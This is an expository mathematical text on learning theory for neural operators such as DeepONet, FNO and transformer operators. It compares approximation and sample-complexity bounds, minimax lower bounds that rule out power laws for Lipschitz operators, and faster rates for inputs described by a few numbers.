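For a general Lipschitz operator, the approximation error in the previous section was about (log P / log log P)^(−1/d₁), where d₁ is the dimension of the input domain. Suppose P grows like √n. The estimation term is then about n^(−1/2), up to powers of log n, and the approximation error is far larger. Since log √n is half of log n, replacing P by n changes only the constant, and the result is the sample bound of Liu and colleagues for DeepONet:

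E ≤ C (log n / log log n)^(−1/d₁).

Replacing P = √n with P = n^(0.1) or P = n^(0.9) changes the constant but not the rate, whereas for ordinary functions a wrong power of n would worsen the exponent. Nearly all of the error bound comes from approximation, because a network with fewer parameters than samples would be too small to represent the operator well even if the data determined its weights perfectly.

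For inputs on a two-dimensional domain, such as the initial temperature of a plate, d₁ = 2. With ten thousand samples, log n / log log n is 9.21/2.22 = 4.15, and raising this to the power −1/2 gives 0.491. With a hundred million samples, the ratio is 18.42/2.91 = 6.32, which gives 0.398. Ten thousand times as much data therefore cuts the bound by 19 percent, whereas it would cut the error by 99 percent under the Monte Carlo rate. Halving the bound from its value at ten thousand samples would take about 5 × 10^30 samples.

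Increasing the training data from ten thousand to a hundred million samples cuts the bound by 34 percent when d₁ = 1, as it is for Burgers' equation, and by 13 percent when d₁ = 3.

Smoother input functions improve the rate only by raising the power of log n. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier bound for networks that represent inputs and outputs by polynomial coefficients. When the functions have s derivatives, the error in that bound falls as (log n)^(−s/(2d₁)). With s = 4 and d₁ = 2, this is 1/log n, so halving the error requires squaring the number of samples.

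Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their general rate is slower than the power laws that experimenters report. The bound may be loose, or the operators in the experiments may be easier to learn than the worst Lipschitz operator. The next section shows that no method can do much better on the whole class of Lipschitz operators, which suggests the second explanation.

### Two different covers

The DeepONet proof uses coverings twice, for unrelated purposes. The balls used to place the sensors in the previous section cover the input domain, an ordinary region of space. A uniform grid of sensors is enough there, and the argument involves no data or probability. The cover in the sample bound consists of networks, and it limits how far the trained network's error on the samples can fall below its expected error.

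The number of sensors still affects the size of the cover of networks because it affects the size of the branch network. The earlier example with d₁ = 2 and ε = 0.1 had 100 sensors and about 10^100 parameters. The cover of networks then has more than exp(10^100) members, and bringing log N / n down to ε² = 0.01 takes about 10^102 samples.

For n training samples, the theorem allows a number of sensors proportional to log n / log log n. This ratio is about 4 for ten thousand samples and 6 for a hundred million. The number of sensors grows slowly because, in the construction, each additional one multiplies the number of parameters by more than 1/ε, and the network soon has too many parameters for the data to support.

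### Bounds based on the size of the weights

A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the largest error the network could make. Bounds based on parameter counts are vacuous for typical experiments. The FNO that Li and colleagues trained on Burgers' equation has 262,144 complex filter entries in its four Fourier layers, and its training set had 1,000 pairs. P/n alone is more than 262, before including the depth factor and the logarithms, while the squared error of a clipped network is at most 4β². The actual relative error was about 1.5 percent.

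One way around this is to measure a class by the size of its weights instead of their number. The usual tool is Rademacher complexity. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training input, and find the network h in the class whose outputs best match the signs:

Rademacher complexity = average over signs of the maximum over h of (1/n) Σ ±h(uᵢ).

A class that can match any pattern of signs can also match noise, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of a good fit to new data. For a class with a single network, the positive and negative terms cancel on average, so the Rademacher complexity of the losses is zero. On average over training sets, the largest gap between test loss and training loss in the class is at most twice this complexity.

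For a finite list of N networks with outputs between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 log N / n). Covering numbers can therefore bound it too, but the result is weaker than before because log N / n is now under a square root. The square root appears because the Rademacher bound covers the gap for every network in the class, including the poor ones whose training errors fluctuate most. In the example with s = 1 and D = 2, balancing the terms would give an exponent of 1/6 instead of 1/4. The advantage of Rademacher complexity is that one can also bound it directly from the weights.

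Gopalani, Karmakar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Size-Independent Generalization Bounds for Deep Operator Nets*, do this for DeepONets whose branch and trunk both have L layers. They remove the layers one at a time, from the output inwards, and each removal contributes a factor that depends on the weights in that layer. For networks that use the absolute value as their nonlinear function, the complexity is at most

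2^(L−1) × (product of L − 1 weight factors) × (size of the inputs) / √M,

where M is the number of training examples, each consisting of an input function and one output point. Neither P nor the width appears in the formula.

The width can still enter through the weight factors. The factor for the last layers is a sum over all pairs of one branch neuron and one trunk neuron. At width 100 there are 10,000 pairs, so the factor stays moderate only if the individual terms are small. The size of the inputs also includes the length of the vector of sensor readings, which grows like the square root of the number of sensors. The bound is informative for wide networks with small weights, but it loosens quickly as layers are added because it multiplies the weight factors. If each factor is 10, the product is 100 for three layers and 100,000 for six. Ignoring the other terms, the bound then drops below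 1 only after ten thousand examples for three layers and ten billion for six.

Gopalani and colleagues remove the explicit 2^(L−1) by using the Huber loss, which is x²/2 for errors x up to a threshold δ and a straight line of slope δ beyond it. The complexity shrinks in proportion to the slope of the loss, so choosing δ = 2^(−(L−1)) cancels the 2^(L−1). Part of this gain comes only from rescaling the loss. A large error x now counts as only about δx, and converting the loss back into an error means dividing by δ, which restores the factor.

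The theorem assumes that the M examples are independent, which requires a new input function for each output point. Gopalani and colleagues used many points per function in their experiment on Burgers' equation and counted every combination as an example. Liu and colleagues' analysis of output points suggests that this overstates the amount of data, since additional points on the same function reduce only the noise. The Burgers' experiment varied the amount of training data for networks of depth 3 and width 100, and the measured gap was correlated with the weight factors divided by √M. Both quantities would tend to fall with more data regardless of the weights, so the correlation is weak evidence for the weight factors themselves.

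Kim and Kang (2022), in *Bounding the Rademacher Complexity of Fourier neural operators*, define a similar capacity for the FNO, a product of one norm per layer. The norm of a Fourier layer includes the filter weights and increases with the number of retained frequencies. Their bound on the gap has the form

C × capacity × (average size of the training inputs) + (a term that falls as n^(−1/2)).

The average size of the inputs does not shrink as n grows, so the first term stays constant and the bound gives no rate. Kim and Kang lose the rate at the step of the proof where they replace the signed sum Σ ±h(uᵢ) with the sum of absolute values. This removes the cancellation between positive and negative terms that produces the 1/√M in the DeepONet bound. The resulting bound is essentially a limit on how large the network's outputs can be.

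The capacity is still useful for comparing networks. Kim and Kang trained FNOs with two Fourier layers on 800 pairs from a Burgers-type equation, varying the number of retained frequencies, the size of a convolution filter and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Across these networks, the correlation between capacity and the measured gap ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the norm. Because n was fixed, the correlation reflects the weights and the architecture. The capacity can help to rank networks trained on the same data, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap or how the gap changes with n.

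For some operators, bounds on weight size do lead to a power law. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Variation Spaces for Encoder–Decoder Neural Operators*, consider operators that are weighted combinations of single neurons, possibly infinitely many, with a finite total weight. They train networks with one hidden layer, placed between a fixed method of turning the input into coefficients and a fixed method of turning coefficients back into a function, and they limit the total weight during training. Apart from logarithms and the error of cutting off the coefficients, the test error is at most of order

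(width)^(−1/2) + n^(−1/4).

The constant in the second term does not depend on the width or the number of coefficients, so unlike the bounds that count parameters, this guarantee never worsens as the network gets wider.

The restriction on the operators is substantial. Yang and Shi show that, with ReLU, a linear operator belongs to their class exactly when its singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal input directions) have a finite sum. The solution operator of the heat equation qualifies at any positive time, because it multiplies a wave with k periods by a factor that falls exponentially with k². The solution operator of an equation that moves a profile at constant speed does not qualify, because its singular values all equal 1 and their sum is infinite.

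General Lipschitz operators are difficult for any bound of this kind because the networks known to approximate them have enormous weights. In the DeepONet construction with 10 sensors and ε = 0.1, the limit on the branch weights is of order 10^17, ignoring constants. The entropy lemma depends on the weight size only through its logarithm, about 39 here, whereas a product of weight norms includes the full weight size.

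A third measure, the pseudo-dimension, is defined without reference to the weights. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose thresholds, one per input, so that every pattern of "above" and "below" is produced by some function in the class. For straight lines a + bx it is 2, because two points allow all four patterns but three never allow all eight. *DeepONet for Solving Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations with Physics-Informed Training* (2024) uses the pseudo-dimension to bound the covering numbers of DeepONets, and the covering numbers to bound their Rademacher complexity.

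For ReLU networks, the pseudo-dimension is at most a constant multiple of P L log P, however large the weights are, so it suits the very deep or large-weight networks that approximation theorems produce. But this limit still grows with the number of parameters and layers, so the resulting error bound is again vacuous for an FNO with hundreds of thousands of parameters and 1,000 training pairs.

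## Limits that no learning method can beat

The slow, logarithmic DeepONet rate of Liu and colleagues is an upper bound on the error of one method. Another architecture, or a method without neural networks, might learn Lipschitz operators much faster. A minimax lower bound determines whether any method can, because it applies to all of them.

A learning method here means a choice of n training inputs, or of a distribution to draw them from, together with a rule that turns the data into a predicted operator. For each method, find the operator in the class on which its expected test error is largest. The minimax error is the smallest such value over all methods:

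minimax error = min over methods of (max over operators of the expected test error).

Analyzing one good method is enough to prove an upper bound on the smallest error achievable with n training pairs. A lower bound must hold for every possible method, including those not yet invented and those with unlimited computing power. Its proof therefore shows that n training pairs carry too little information to identify the operator, whatever method is used.

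*Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning* (Adcock, Maier and Parhi, 2026) proves lower bounds on the error of any learning method for bounded Lipschitz operators when each training output has Gaussian noise of size σ. The input functions must have independent random coefficients along their principal directions, and each coefficient must be reasonably likely to take small values. Gaussian and uniform coefficients both meet this condition. The formulas here assume a Lipschitz constant of 1 for brevity.

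### Functions that noisy data cannot separate

The argument works even for ordinary functions of two variables. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from the square [−1, 1]², and each output is a single number with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1.

1. Divide the square into 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells with sides of 0.02. Give each cell a bump that is zero on the cell's edges and rises to 0.007 in the middle. A higher bump of the same shape could be too steep for the Lipschitz condition.
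2. Switch each bump on or off independently. This gives 2^10,000 functions, but many of them differ in only one cell. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, a result from coding theory, guarantees a selection of at least 2^1,250 functions in which any two differ in at least 1,250 cells. The average distance between any two is then at least 0.00022.
3. Work out how much the data reveal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data distinguish one hypothesis from another. Between a function in the selection and the zero function, one noisy reading contributes (difference)²/(2σ²), which is at most 0.0025 wherever the input lies. The contributions of separate readings add up.
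4. Apply Fano's inequality. Singling out one of M functions requires a total divergence comparable to log M, which is at least 866 here. If the total is at most a sixteenth of that, about 54, every method fails on at least one function in the selection: with a probability of at least 85 percent, its error is at least half the distance in step 2.

The last step works because a method with a smaller error could identify the function by picking the member of the selection closest to its prediction. The total divergence stays below 54 for up to about 21,600 readings, so a method needs more than that.

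The resulting limit on the error, 0.00011, is very small because the proof is loose by large constant factors. The rate at which the limit falls is more informative. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many cells, so log M quadruples. The bumps are also half as high, so each reading contributes a quarter as much information. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many readings, so the limit falls as n^(−1/4). The upper bound for Lipschitz functions of two variables in the previous section has the same exponent, so no method can improve on that exponent.

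With D variables, halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of cells by 2^D and the number of readings required by 2^(D+2). The limit therefore falls as n^(−1/(D+2)), which again matches the upper bound.

The cells in step 1 form a packing, a collection of non-overlapping balls inside a set (here the balls are squares). The packing number at radius r is the largest number of balls of radius r that fit. It is closely related to the covering number:

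- Two centres in a packing are more than 2r apart, so no ball of radius r contains both. The covering number at radius r is therefore at least the packing number.
- If no further ball fits, every point of the set lies within 2r of some centre. The covering number at radius 2r is therefore at most the packing number.

The functions selected in step 2 also form a packing, but in a space of functions instead of a square. An upper bound on the error uses a cover to limit how many candidates a learning method has to distinguish using the data, while a lower bound uses a packing to show that there are that many.

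### Infinitely many directions

For operators, Adcock, Maier and Parhi place the bumps along only the first D principal directions of the inputs. Each combination of bumps assigns a number to every input function. Multiplying this number by one fixed output function gives an operator, so the difficulty comes entirely from the inputs.

The cells must now be narrower in directions where the inputs vary less, and narrower bumps must be lower to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the covariance eigenvalues and S = 1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_D, the limit becomes

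E ≥ c q^D S^(−1/2) (n/(σ²S))^(−1/(D+2)),

once n is large enough. Here c and q are positive constants, and q is less than 1. The factor S^(−1/2) accounts for the lower bumps. The factor q^D arises because bumps with a sharp peak fill little of their cells when D is large, and because the box containing the cells may hold only a small fraction of the inputs.

For any fixed whole number D, the limit is proportional to n^(−1/(D+2)). If a method guaranteed an error of order n^(−1/10) for all Lipschitz operators, it would violate the limit for D = 9, which is of order n^(−1/11), once n was large enough. The same argument, with a large enough D, rules out every other negative power of n.

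Adcock, Maier and Parhi call this the curse of sample complexity. It holds however quickly the eigenvalues fall, as long as none of them is zero. The eigenvalues of the Burgers inputs fall fast, but the error for the hardest Lipschitz operators still doesn't follow a power law. As the required error shrinks, more directions matter, and each one slows the rate.

### Rates for different covariance eigenvalues

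To find the strongest limit for a given n, choose D to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Taking logarithms and ignoring smaller terms gives

log(1/E) ≤ ½ log S + D log(1/q) + (log n)/D.

More directions reduce the last term but increase the first two. Suppose the eigenvalues are λ_j = exp(−t j^w), with w at least 1. Then ½ log S is about tD^w/2, and the best D is of order (log n)^(1/(w+1)). Substituting this gives a limit of the form

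E ≈ exp(−C (log n)^(w/(w+1))).

When w = 1, each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the useful number of directions is of order √(log n). That square root is only 3.4 for n = 100,000 samples and reaches 5 at about 72 billion.

Adcock, Maier and Parhi achieve this form of rate with a simple method. It divides the first D directions into cells and predicts, for any new input, the average of the training outputs in the same cell. Its error comes mainly from noise, the width of the cells and the directions it ignores. Ignoring the directions after D adds an error of about exp(−tD^w/2), apart from less important factors, and the height of the bumps in the lower bound falls at the same rate.

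The upper and lower bounds have different values of C, however, so the theorem fixes the shape of the curve but not the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. With other eigenvalues, even the shapes may differ:

| Eigenvalues λ_j | Limit for every method | Error of the cell-averaging method |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−exp(tj)) | n^(−C/log log n) | n^(−C/log log n) |
| exp(−t j^w), w ≥ 1 | exp(−C (log n)^(w/(w+1))) | exp(−C (log n)^(w/(w+1))) |
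| exp(−t j^w), w < 1 | exp(−C (log n)^(1/2)) | exp(−C (log n)^(w/(w+1))) |
| j^(−τ), τ > 1 | exp(−C (log n)^(1/2)) | (log n / log log n)^(−(τ−1)/2) |

In the last two rows, the limit does not depend on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Adcock, Maier and Parhi attribute this to the factor q^D. When the eigenvalues fall slowly, S grows slowly too, and q^D then prevents the proof from using more directions. They believe the factor is an artefact and conjecture a true rate of about (log n)^(−τ/2) in the last row.

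A power law is also impossible for operators with any fixed number of bounded derivatives. The bumps must be even lower for these smoother operators, but the proof can still use arbitrarily many directions. When w is at least 1, the rate keeps the same form, possibly with a different C.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because C is inside an exponential. With w = 1 and n = 100,000, exp(−C√(log n)) is 0.034 for C = 1 and 0.0011 for C = 2. Adcock, Maier and Parhi do not track how C depends on the number of derivatives, so their theorem does not rule out that smoothness reduces the error a great deal in practice.

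### Exact data

The limits above depend on n/σ², so they become vacuous as the noise σ goes to zero. Limits for nearly noise-free solver data therefore need a separate argument.

If the domain of a function of D variables is divided into 2n cells, n exact readings leave at least n cells empty, wherever the inputs lie. A function f that has a bump in each empty cell and is zero elsewhere produces the same data as −f, namely n zeros, so a method must return the same prediction for both. Its error on at least one of them is at least the average size of f. For Lipschitz functions, the width and height of the bumps shrink as n^(−1/D), so the lower limit on the error falls at that rate. With D = 2, the rate is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) for noisy data.

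Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mhaskar (2024), in *Data Complexity Estimates for Operator Learning*, extended bounds of this kind to operators before the work on noisy data. They embed a problem with D variables in the operator problem and let D grow in proportion to log n. This makes n^(−1/D) constant; it equals 1/e, or about 0.37, when D = log n. The embedding contributes the remaining factor in the bound, which is a power of D and hence a power of log n.

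This works only if the other constants do not shrink exponentially with D. A bump that falls linearly from its peak in each direction has an average height of only 2^(−D) times its maximum, about one millionth for D = 20. Kovachki and colleagues instead use bumps with flat tops. If the flat part covers 95 percent of the cell in each of 20 directions, the average is at least 36 percent of the maximum. The sides are 20 times as steep, so the bump must be about 20 times lower, but this loss is far smaller than a factor of a million.

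Kovachki and colleagues show that if the input functions have s bounded derivatives on a d₁-dimensional domain, and a method must be accurate on every input, its error for operators with k bounded derivatives falls no faster than (log n)^(−(s/d₁+1)k). With s = k = 1 and d₁ = 2, the exponent of log n is −1.5. The DeepONet bound has an exponent of about −0.5, but it is for the average error, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, both are powers of log n, so the slow DeepONet rate is due more to the size of the operator class than to a weakness of DeepONet.

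They also prove a limit for the average error when the inputs are Gaussian. In *A short tour of operator learning theory*, Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen (2026) combine it with the upper bound from the noisy setting. A limit for exact data also applies to noisy data, because anyone with exact data could add noise and then use the noisy method. For Gaussian inputs with eigenvalues proportional to j^(−τ), the minimax error for Lipschitz operators therefore satisfies

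c (log n)^(−(τ/2+3)) ≤ minimax error ≤ C (log n / log log n)^(−(τ−1)/2),

with or without noise. For large n, this lower limit is stronger than the one in the last row of the table.

The random initial conditions in the Burgers experiment have τ = 4. For the hardest Lipschitz operators on those inputs, the error therefore scales as a power of log n with an exponent between −5 and −1.5, ignoring log log n. The conjectured exponent is −2. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training pairs would cut the error by 64 percent at the conjectured rate and by 90 percent at the Monte Carlo rate.

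For Gaussian inputs and exact data, Adcock, Griebel and Maier (2024) calculate the minimax error exactly in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Lipschitz Operators with respect to Gaussian Measures*. They allow measurements much more general than evaluating the operator at one input, such as a weighted average of its outputs over all inputs. Their class consists of Lipschitz operators, bounded or not, for which the mean squared size of the output plus the mean squared size of a weighted derivative is at most 1.

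They write each operator as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. Consider operators whose output is a single number. For a polynomial of degree g₁ in the first principal direction, g₂ in the second, and so on, the largest coefficient that the class allows is

(1 + g₁/λ₁ + g₂/λ₂ + …)^(−1/2).

For example, suppose λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1/4. The constant polynomial has a limit of 1, and polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 in the first direction have limits of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. The polynomial of degree 1 in the second direction has a lower limit than any of these, 0.45. When the limits for all polynomials are sorted in decreasing order, the minimax error with n measurements is exactly the limit in position n + 1. Measuring the coefficients of the first n polynomials achieves this error.

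Counting polynomials shows why the error cannot follow a power law in the number of measurements n. Using the first D directions alone, the number of polynomials whose limit exceeds ε grows like ε^(−2D), so the error after n measurements is at least of order n^(−1/(2D)). This holds for every D, and the exponent 1/(2D) approaches zero as D grows. When the output is a function, the same formula holds with modified eigenvalues that fall more slowly.

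### A curve that can pass for a power law

For eigenvalues λ_j = exp(−tj), Adcock, Griebel and Maier also determine the leading constant. The minimax error behaves like

exp(−√(t log n / 2)).

Take t = 2, so that each direction has 13.5 percent of the variance of the one before. The error is then about exp(−√(log n)), and its slope on a log-log plot is

−1/(2√(log n)).

A different t multiplies the slope by a constant but does not affect how it changes with n. Between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the slope goes from −0.190 to −0.147, a fall of 22.5 percent:

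| n | exp(−√(log n)) | Power law through the first and third points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0722 | 0.0722 |
| 10,000 | 0.0481 | 0.0493 |
| 100,000 | 0.0336 | 0.0336 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0073 |

A power law with an exponent of 0.166 is only about 2 percent off in the middle of the range from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Repeated training runs can easily differ by more than that, so an experimenter with data from this range would have little reason to reject the power law. But when extrapolated to a billion samples, the power law underestimates the error by about 31 percent.

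More data would eventually reveal the curvature, but the slope halves only when log n quadruples, for example when n grows from 1,000 samples to a trillion. If the eigenvalues fall doubly exponentially, as in the first row of the earlier table, the curve is even straighter. Adcock, Maier and Parhi show that the error in this case falls at least as fast as n^(−C/b) for all n/σ² up to exp(exp(b)). Increasing b from 3 to 4 raises that limit from about 500 million to 5 × 10^23 but reduces the guaranteed exponent by only a quarter.

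Slower eigenvalue decay makes the difference easier to see. At the conjectured rate of (log n)^(−2) for Burgers-type inputs, the slope would fall by 40 percent between 1,000 and 100,000 samples.

### Choosing the training inputs

The lower bounds hold even when an experimenter generates data with a solver and chooses which inputs to run, because their definition of a method includes that choice. In the proof for noisy data, each reading adds at most a fixed amount of information, wherever its input lies. In the proof for exact data, n inputs leave at least n of the 2n cells empty, however they are placed.

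Choosing each input after seeing the earlier outputs does not restore a power law either. The exact formula of Adcock, Griebel and Maier for the smallest worst-case error also covers measurements chosen in this way. The best fixed list of measurements achieves the same error, so adapting does not improve even the constant. That list consists of Hermite coefficients, however, which a solver cannot supply directly. For solver runs, the formula therefore shows that neither fixed nor adaptive choices can achieve a smaller worst-case error, but not that the two are equally good.

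Random inputs can do nearly as well as carefully placed ones. For their cell-averaging method, Adcock, Maier and Parhi obtain the same error bound, up to a constant, whether every cell gets the same number of inputs or the inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole box. Random draws leave some cells with fewer inputs than average, but rarely far fewer. If a cell receives 100 inputs on average, the probability that it receives 50 or fewer is below 4 in a million.

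Both designs differ from the usual experiment, in which the training inputs are drawn from the test distribution. Gaussian test inputs cluster near the centre of the box and vary in directions beyond the first D, which the designs leave out. The lower bounds still apply to the usual experiment, because drawing inputs from the test distribution is one of the permitted choices. But the upper bounds in the table rely on the two designs, so they do not prove that ordinary training data achieve the same rates.

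These results concern the hardest operator in a very large class. Concentrating the training inputs in a small region of input space could still help with a particular operator, for instance one that changes rapidly only in that region.

### Why a particular equation can be easier

A minimax limit applies to a class of operators, not to each operator in it. If the class contained only the Burgers solution operator, the minimax error would be zero, because a method could return that operator whatever the data. The limit arises because a method that relies only on the Lipschitz condition has to handle every combination of bumps. The hard combinations also change as n grows, using narrower cells and more directions.

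There is no physical reason to expect the solution operator of a viscous fluid to contain thousands of unrelated bumps. A method that works well for operators with more structure can therefore learn them faster than the limit allows, though it will do badly on some other Lipschitz operators. For example, Kovachki and colleagues prove that the error can fall as a power of n for classes of operators that FNOs of moderate size approximate well. A later section covers this result.

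Some operators in applications have little smoothness. Adcock, Griebel and Maier give the example of the operator that maps the shape of an obstacle to the resting shape of an elastic membrane stretched over it. Raising an obstacle that lies below the membrane has no effect until the two touch, after which the membrane moves with it. Because of this sudden change, the operator is not differentiable, though it is Lipschitz. It is still easier to learn than the combinations of bumps, because a kink where contact begins is much simpler than an arbitrary pattern over many directions.

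Adcock, Griebel and Maier suggest that the class of Lipschitz operators may be too large to describe the operators found in practice, while the class of holomorphic operators is too small. Brugiapaglia and colleagues list finding practically relevant classes that still allow power laws in n as an open problem.

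## Power laws for inputs described by a few numbers

The minimax limits rule out a power law for Lipschitz operators because the inputs can vary in infinitely many directions. If the inputs vary in only b directions, an operator acting on them depends on just b numbers. The error bounds then become power laws with exponents that depend on b, even for arbitrary Lipschitz operators.

### Inputs built from b fixed functions

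Suppose every input has the form

u = α₁ω₁ + … + α_b ω_b,

where ω₁, …, ω_b are fixed functions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and only the coefficients α₁, …, α_b vary. An initial condition for Burgers' equation made of a constant plus waves with one, two and three periods has this form, with b = 7. Liu and colleagues adapt their DeepONet construction to such inputs:

1. Sensors record u at n_x grid points. On a suitable grid, each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the readings, so one linear layer recovers all b coefficients exactly. For the seven waves, seven equally spaced sensors are enough.
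2. The distance between two inputs equals the distance between their lists of coefficients. A Lipschitz functional of u is therefore a Lipschitz function of b variables, with the same constant.
3. A grid of about ε^(−b) bumps approximates this function to within ε.
4. The output domain has dimension d₂ and needs about ε^(−d₂) grid points, each with its own branch network.

Multiplying the last two counts gives P ≈ ε^(−(b+d₂)), so the approximation error falls as

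P^(−1/(b+d₂)),

up to logarithms. In the general construction, every sensor added a variable, and the number of sensors had to grow as ε shrank. Here, extra sensors add readings but no variables, so the input dimension d₁ drops out of the exponent. The output dimension d₂ hardly mattered beside an exponential, but now it counts as much as b.

The user doesn't have to supply the basis, because training adjusts the first layer's weights along with the others. In the theorem, each bump subnetwork has its own copy of that layer, which multiplies the parameter count by up to n_x, although the subnetworks could share a single copy. The number of bumps also contains a factor of about (√b)^b, which is 100,000 for b = 10. When d₂ = 2, this raises the error at a fixed P by a factor of only 100,000^(1/12), or 2.6.

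The rate in the number of samples follows from the balancing argument for covering numbers. The bound on the squared error is about

ε² + ε^(−(b+d₂))/n,

and the two terms are equal when ε^(2+b+d₂) = 1/n. The test error therefore falls as

n^(−1/(2+b+d₂)),

again up to logarithms.

For b = 10 and d₂ = 2, the exponents are 1/12 for parameters and 1/14 for samples. Halving the error bound takes 2^12 = 4,096 times as many parameters or 2^14 = 16,384 times as many samples. The best P grows as n^(12/14), so a network trained on 16,384 times as much data should have 4,096 times as many parameters.

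With two-dimensional input domains, halving the general Lipschitz bound from its value at ten thousand samples takes about 5 × 10^30 samples. Halving the power-law bound from its value at ten thousand samples takes 164 million. However, the power-law bound is lower only when the number of samples is large. If all constants equal 1, the general bound is 0.49 at ten thousand samples and the power-law bound is 0.52. At a hundred million samples, they are 0.40 and 0.27.

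The theorem requires the operator to be Lipschitz, meaning that the largest pointwise change in the output is at most a constant times the L² change in the input. Restricting the inputs also allows more operators to meet this condition. For example, the operator that moves a profile at constant speed does not meet it for general inputs, because a narrow spike can be tall and still have a small L² norm. Liu and colleagues show that this operator does meet it for inputs built from b Fourier waves, with a Lipschitz constant of √b.

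### Why the output dimension can disappear

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Nonparametric Estimation of Operators between Infinite Dimensional Spaces*, study encoder–decoder methods. These generalise PCA-Net: an encoder reduces the input to b numbers, and a decoder builds the output from d_out numbers. Up to constants and logarithms, the test error is at most

d_out^((4+b)/(4+2b)) n^(−1/(2+b)) + (input encoding error) + (output encoding error).

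The encoding errors measure what the two short lists of numbers leave out. If both encoding errors are zero, the learned operator's error falls as n^(−1/(2+b)). For b = 10, halving that error then takes 4,096 times as many samples instead of 16,384.

The exponent does not contain d₂ because the number of outputs is fixed. Each output coefficient is a function of b variables, so additional coefficients multiply the error without changing its rate. But the output encoding error does not shrink with n unless d_out grows. If the outputs have Lipschitz first derivatives on a two-dimensional domain and the decoder uses polynomials, this error falls as 1/d_out. Balancing it against the first term for b = 10 then gives a rate of n^(−1/19), which is slower than the n^(−1/14) for DeepONet, which requires only Lipschitz outputs.

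The two theorems also assume different data. The encoder–decoder method receives complete output functions, whereas the DeepONet theorem holds even with a single noisy reading per output function. With one reading, each example is a sample of a Lipschitz function of b + d₂ variables: the b coefficients and the d₂ coordinates of the reading's position. The lower bound for noisy data in the previous section then implies that no method can improve on the exponent 1/(2+b+d₂).

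When the training data contain complete output functions, d₂ does not affect the exponent, at least for a simple enough method. With about ε^(−b) cells, the cell-averaging method of the previous section has a squared error from noise of about ε^(−b)/n, whatever the output dimension. Balancing this against ε² gives an error of about n^(−1/(2+b)). With noisy data, this exponent is the best possible, because the operators include every Lipschitz function of b variables multiplied by a fixed output function.

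When the encoder comes from principal component analysis, half of the data goes into finding the directions. This adds a term of order n^(−1/4) to Liu and colleagues' bound on the test error. For b above 2, this term falls faster than n^(−1/(2+b)). Noise in the outputs can also tilt the estimated output directions, and the bound then contains terms that do not shrink as n grows.

### Inputs on a curved surface

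Counting basis functions can greatly overstate how many numbers are needed to describe an input. For example, an input might be a Gaussian pulse with a standard deviation of 0.02, centred anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 on an interval of length 1. The position of its centre determines the whole function, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet a Fourier series needs 29 coefficients to capture 99 percent of the pulse's squared size, because the set of pulses is a curve that bends through many dimensions.

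An autoencoder can find such a description from data. It consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses the grid values of an input to b numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the grid values from them. In *Generalization Error Guaranteed Auto-Encoder-Based Nonlinear Model Reduction for Operator Learning*, Liu, Dahal and colleagues (2024) train an autoencoder on the inputs in one half of the data, then use the other half to train another network that maps the b numbers to the output.

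The theorem assumes that an invertible map, Lipschitz in both directions, connects the set of inputs to a b-dimensional cube. The set may be curved, but it cannot close up on itself, as it would if the pulse could sit anywhere on a ring.

The bound on the squared error falls as n^(−1/(2+b)), so the test error falls as

n^(−1/(4+2b)),

which is half the encoder–decoder exponent. For b = 10, halving the error takes about 17 million times as many samples. The autoencoder is still far better for the pulse. With b = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples, compared with about two billion times for an encoder that uses 29 Fourier coefficients.

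The network sizes in the theorem indicate where the factor of two comes from. The autoencoder has about n^(b/(2+b)) parameters, enough for an accuracy of δ = n^(−1/(2+b)), which matches the encoder–decoder rate. The second network has only about the square root of that many parameters, enough for an accuracy of √δ. A loss of this kind arises when a network that is accurate to ε on perfect codes can magnify errors in the codes by up to 1/ε. The total error is then about ε + δ/ε, which is smallest at ε = √δ.

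In the encoder–decoder paper, Liu and colleagues also consider a known encoder whose codes are long lists of numbers but lie on a smooth b-dimensional surface. The first term of the bound again falls as n^(−1/(2+b)), and the length of the codes affects only the constant. The slower autoencoder rate therefore comes from having to learn the coordinates, not from curvature alone. No lower bound shows that this slower rate is unavoidable.

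Yan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network*, avoid coordinates altogether. They require only that balls of radius r can cover the set of inputs using at most C r^(−b) balls, which allows curved sets and closed loops. Their network is a transformer, an architecture built around attention layers, which compute weighted averages. In the construction, the network stores the true outputs G(u₁), G(u₂), … for the centres of the balls. For a new input u, it averages the stored outputs with weights proportional to

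exp(−M ‖u − u_k‖²),

where M is a large constant, so nearby centres dominate. This depends only on distances between functions, so the shape of the set does not matter.

When the operator and output functions are Lipschitz and the input functions have α derivatives, the test error falls as n^(−1/(2+b+d₂+6d₁/α)), up to logarithms. The term 6d₁/α arises because the network computes distances from grid values, and a more accurate network needs a finer grid. DeepONet avoids this term because a fixed grid determines the b coefficients exactly.

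The table compares the four bounds for b = 10 and d₂ = 2, taking d₁ = 2 and α = 4 for the transformer:

| Method | Condition on the inputs | Exponent of n | Samples to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder, exact encoding | b known coefficients | −1/(2+b) | 4,096 times |
| DeepONet | b fixed basis functions | −1/(2+b+d₂) | 16,384 times |
| Transformer | covering number of order r^(−b) | −1/(2+b+d₂+6d₁/α) | 131,072 times |
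| Autoencoder | curved image of a b-dimensional cube | −1/(4+2b) | 16,777,216 times |

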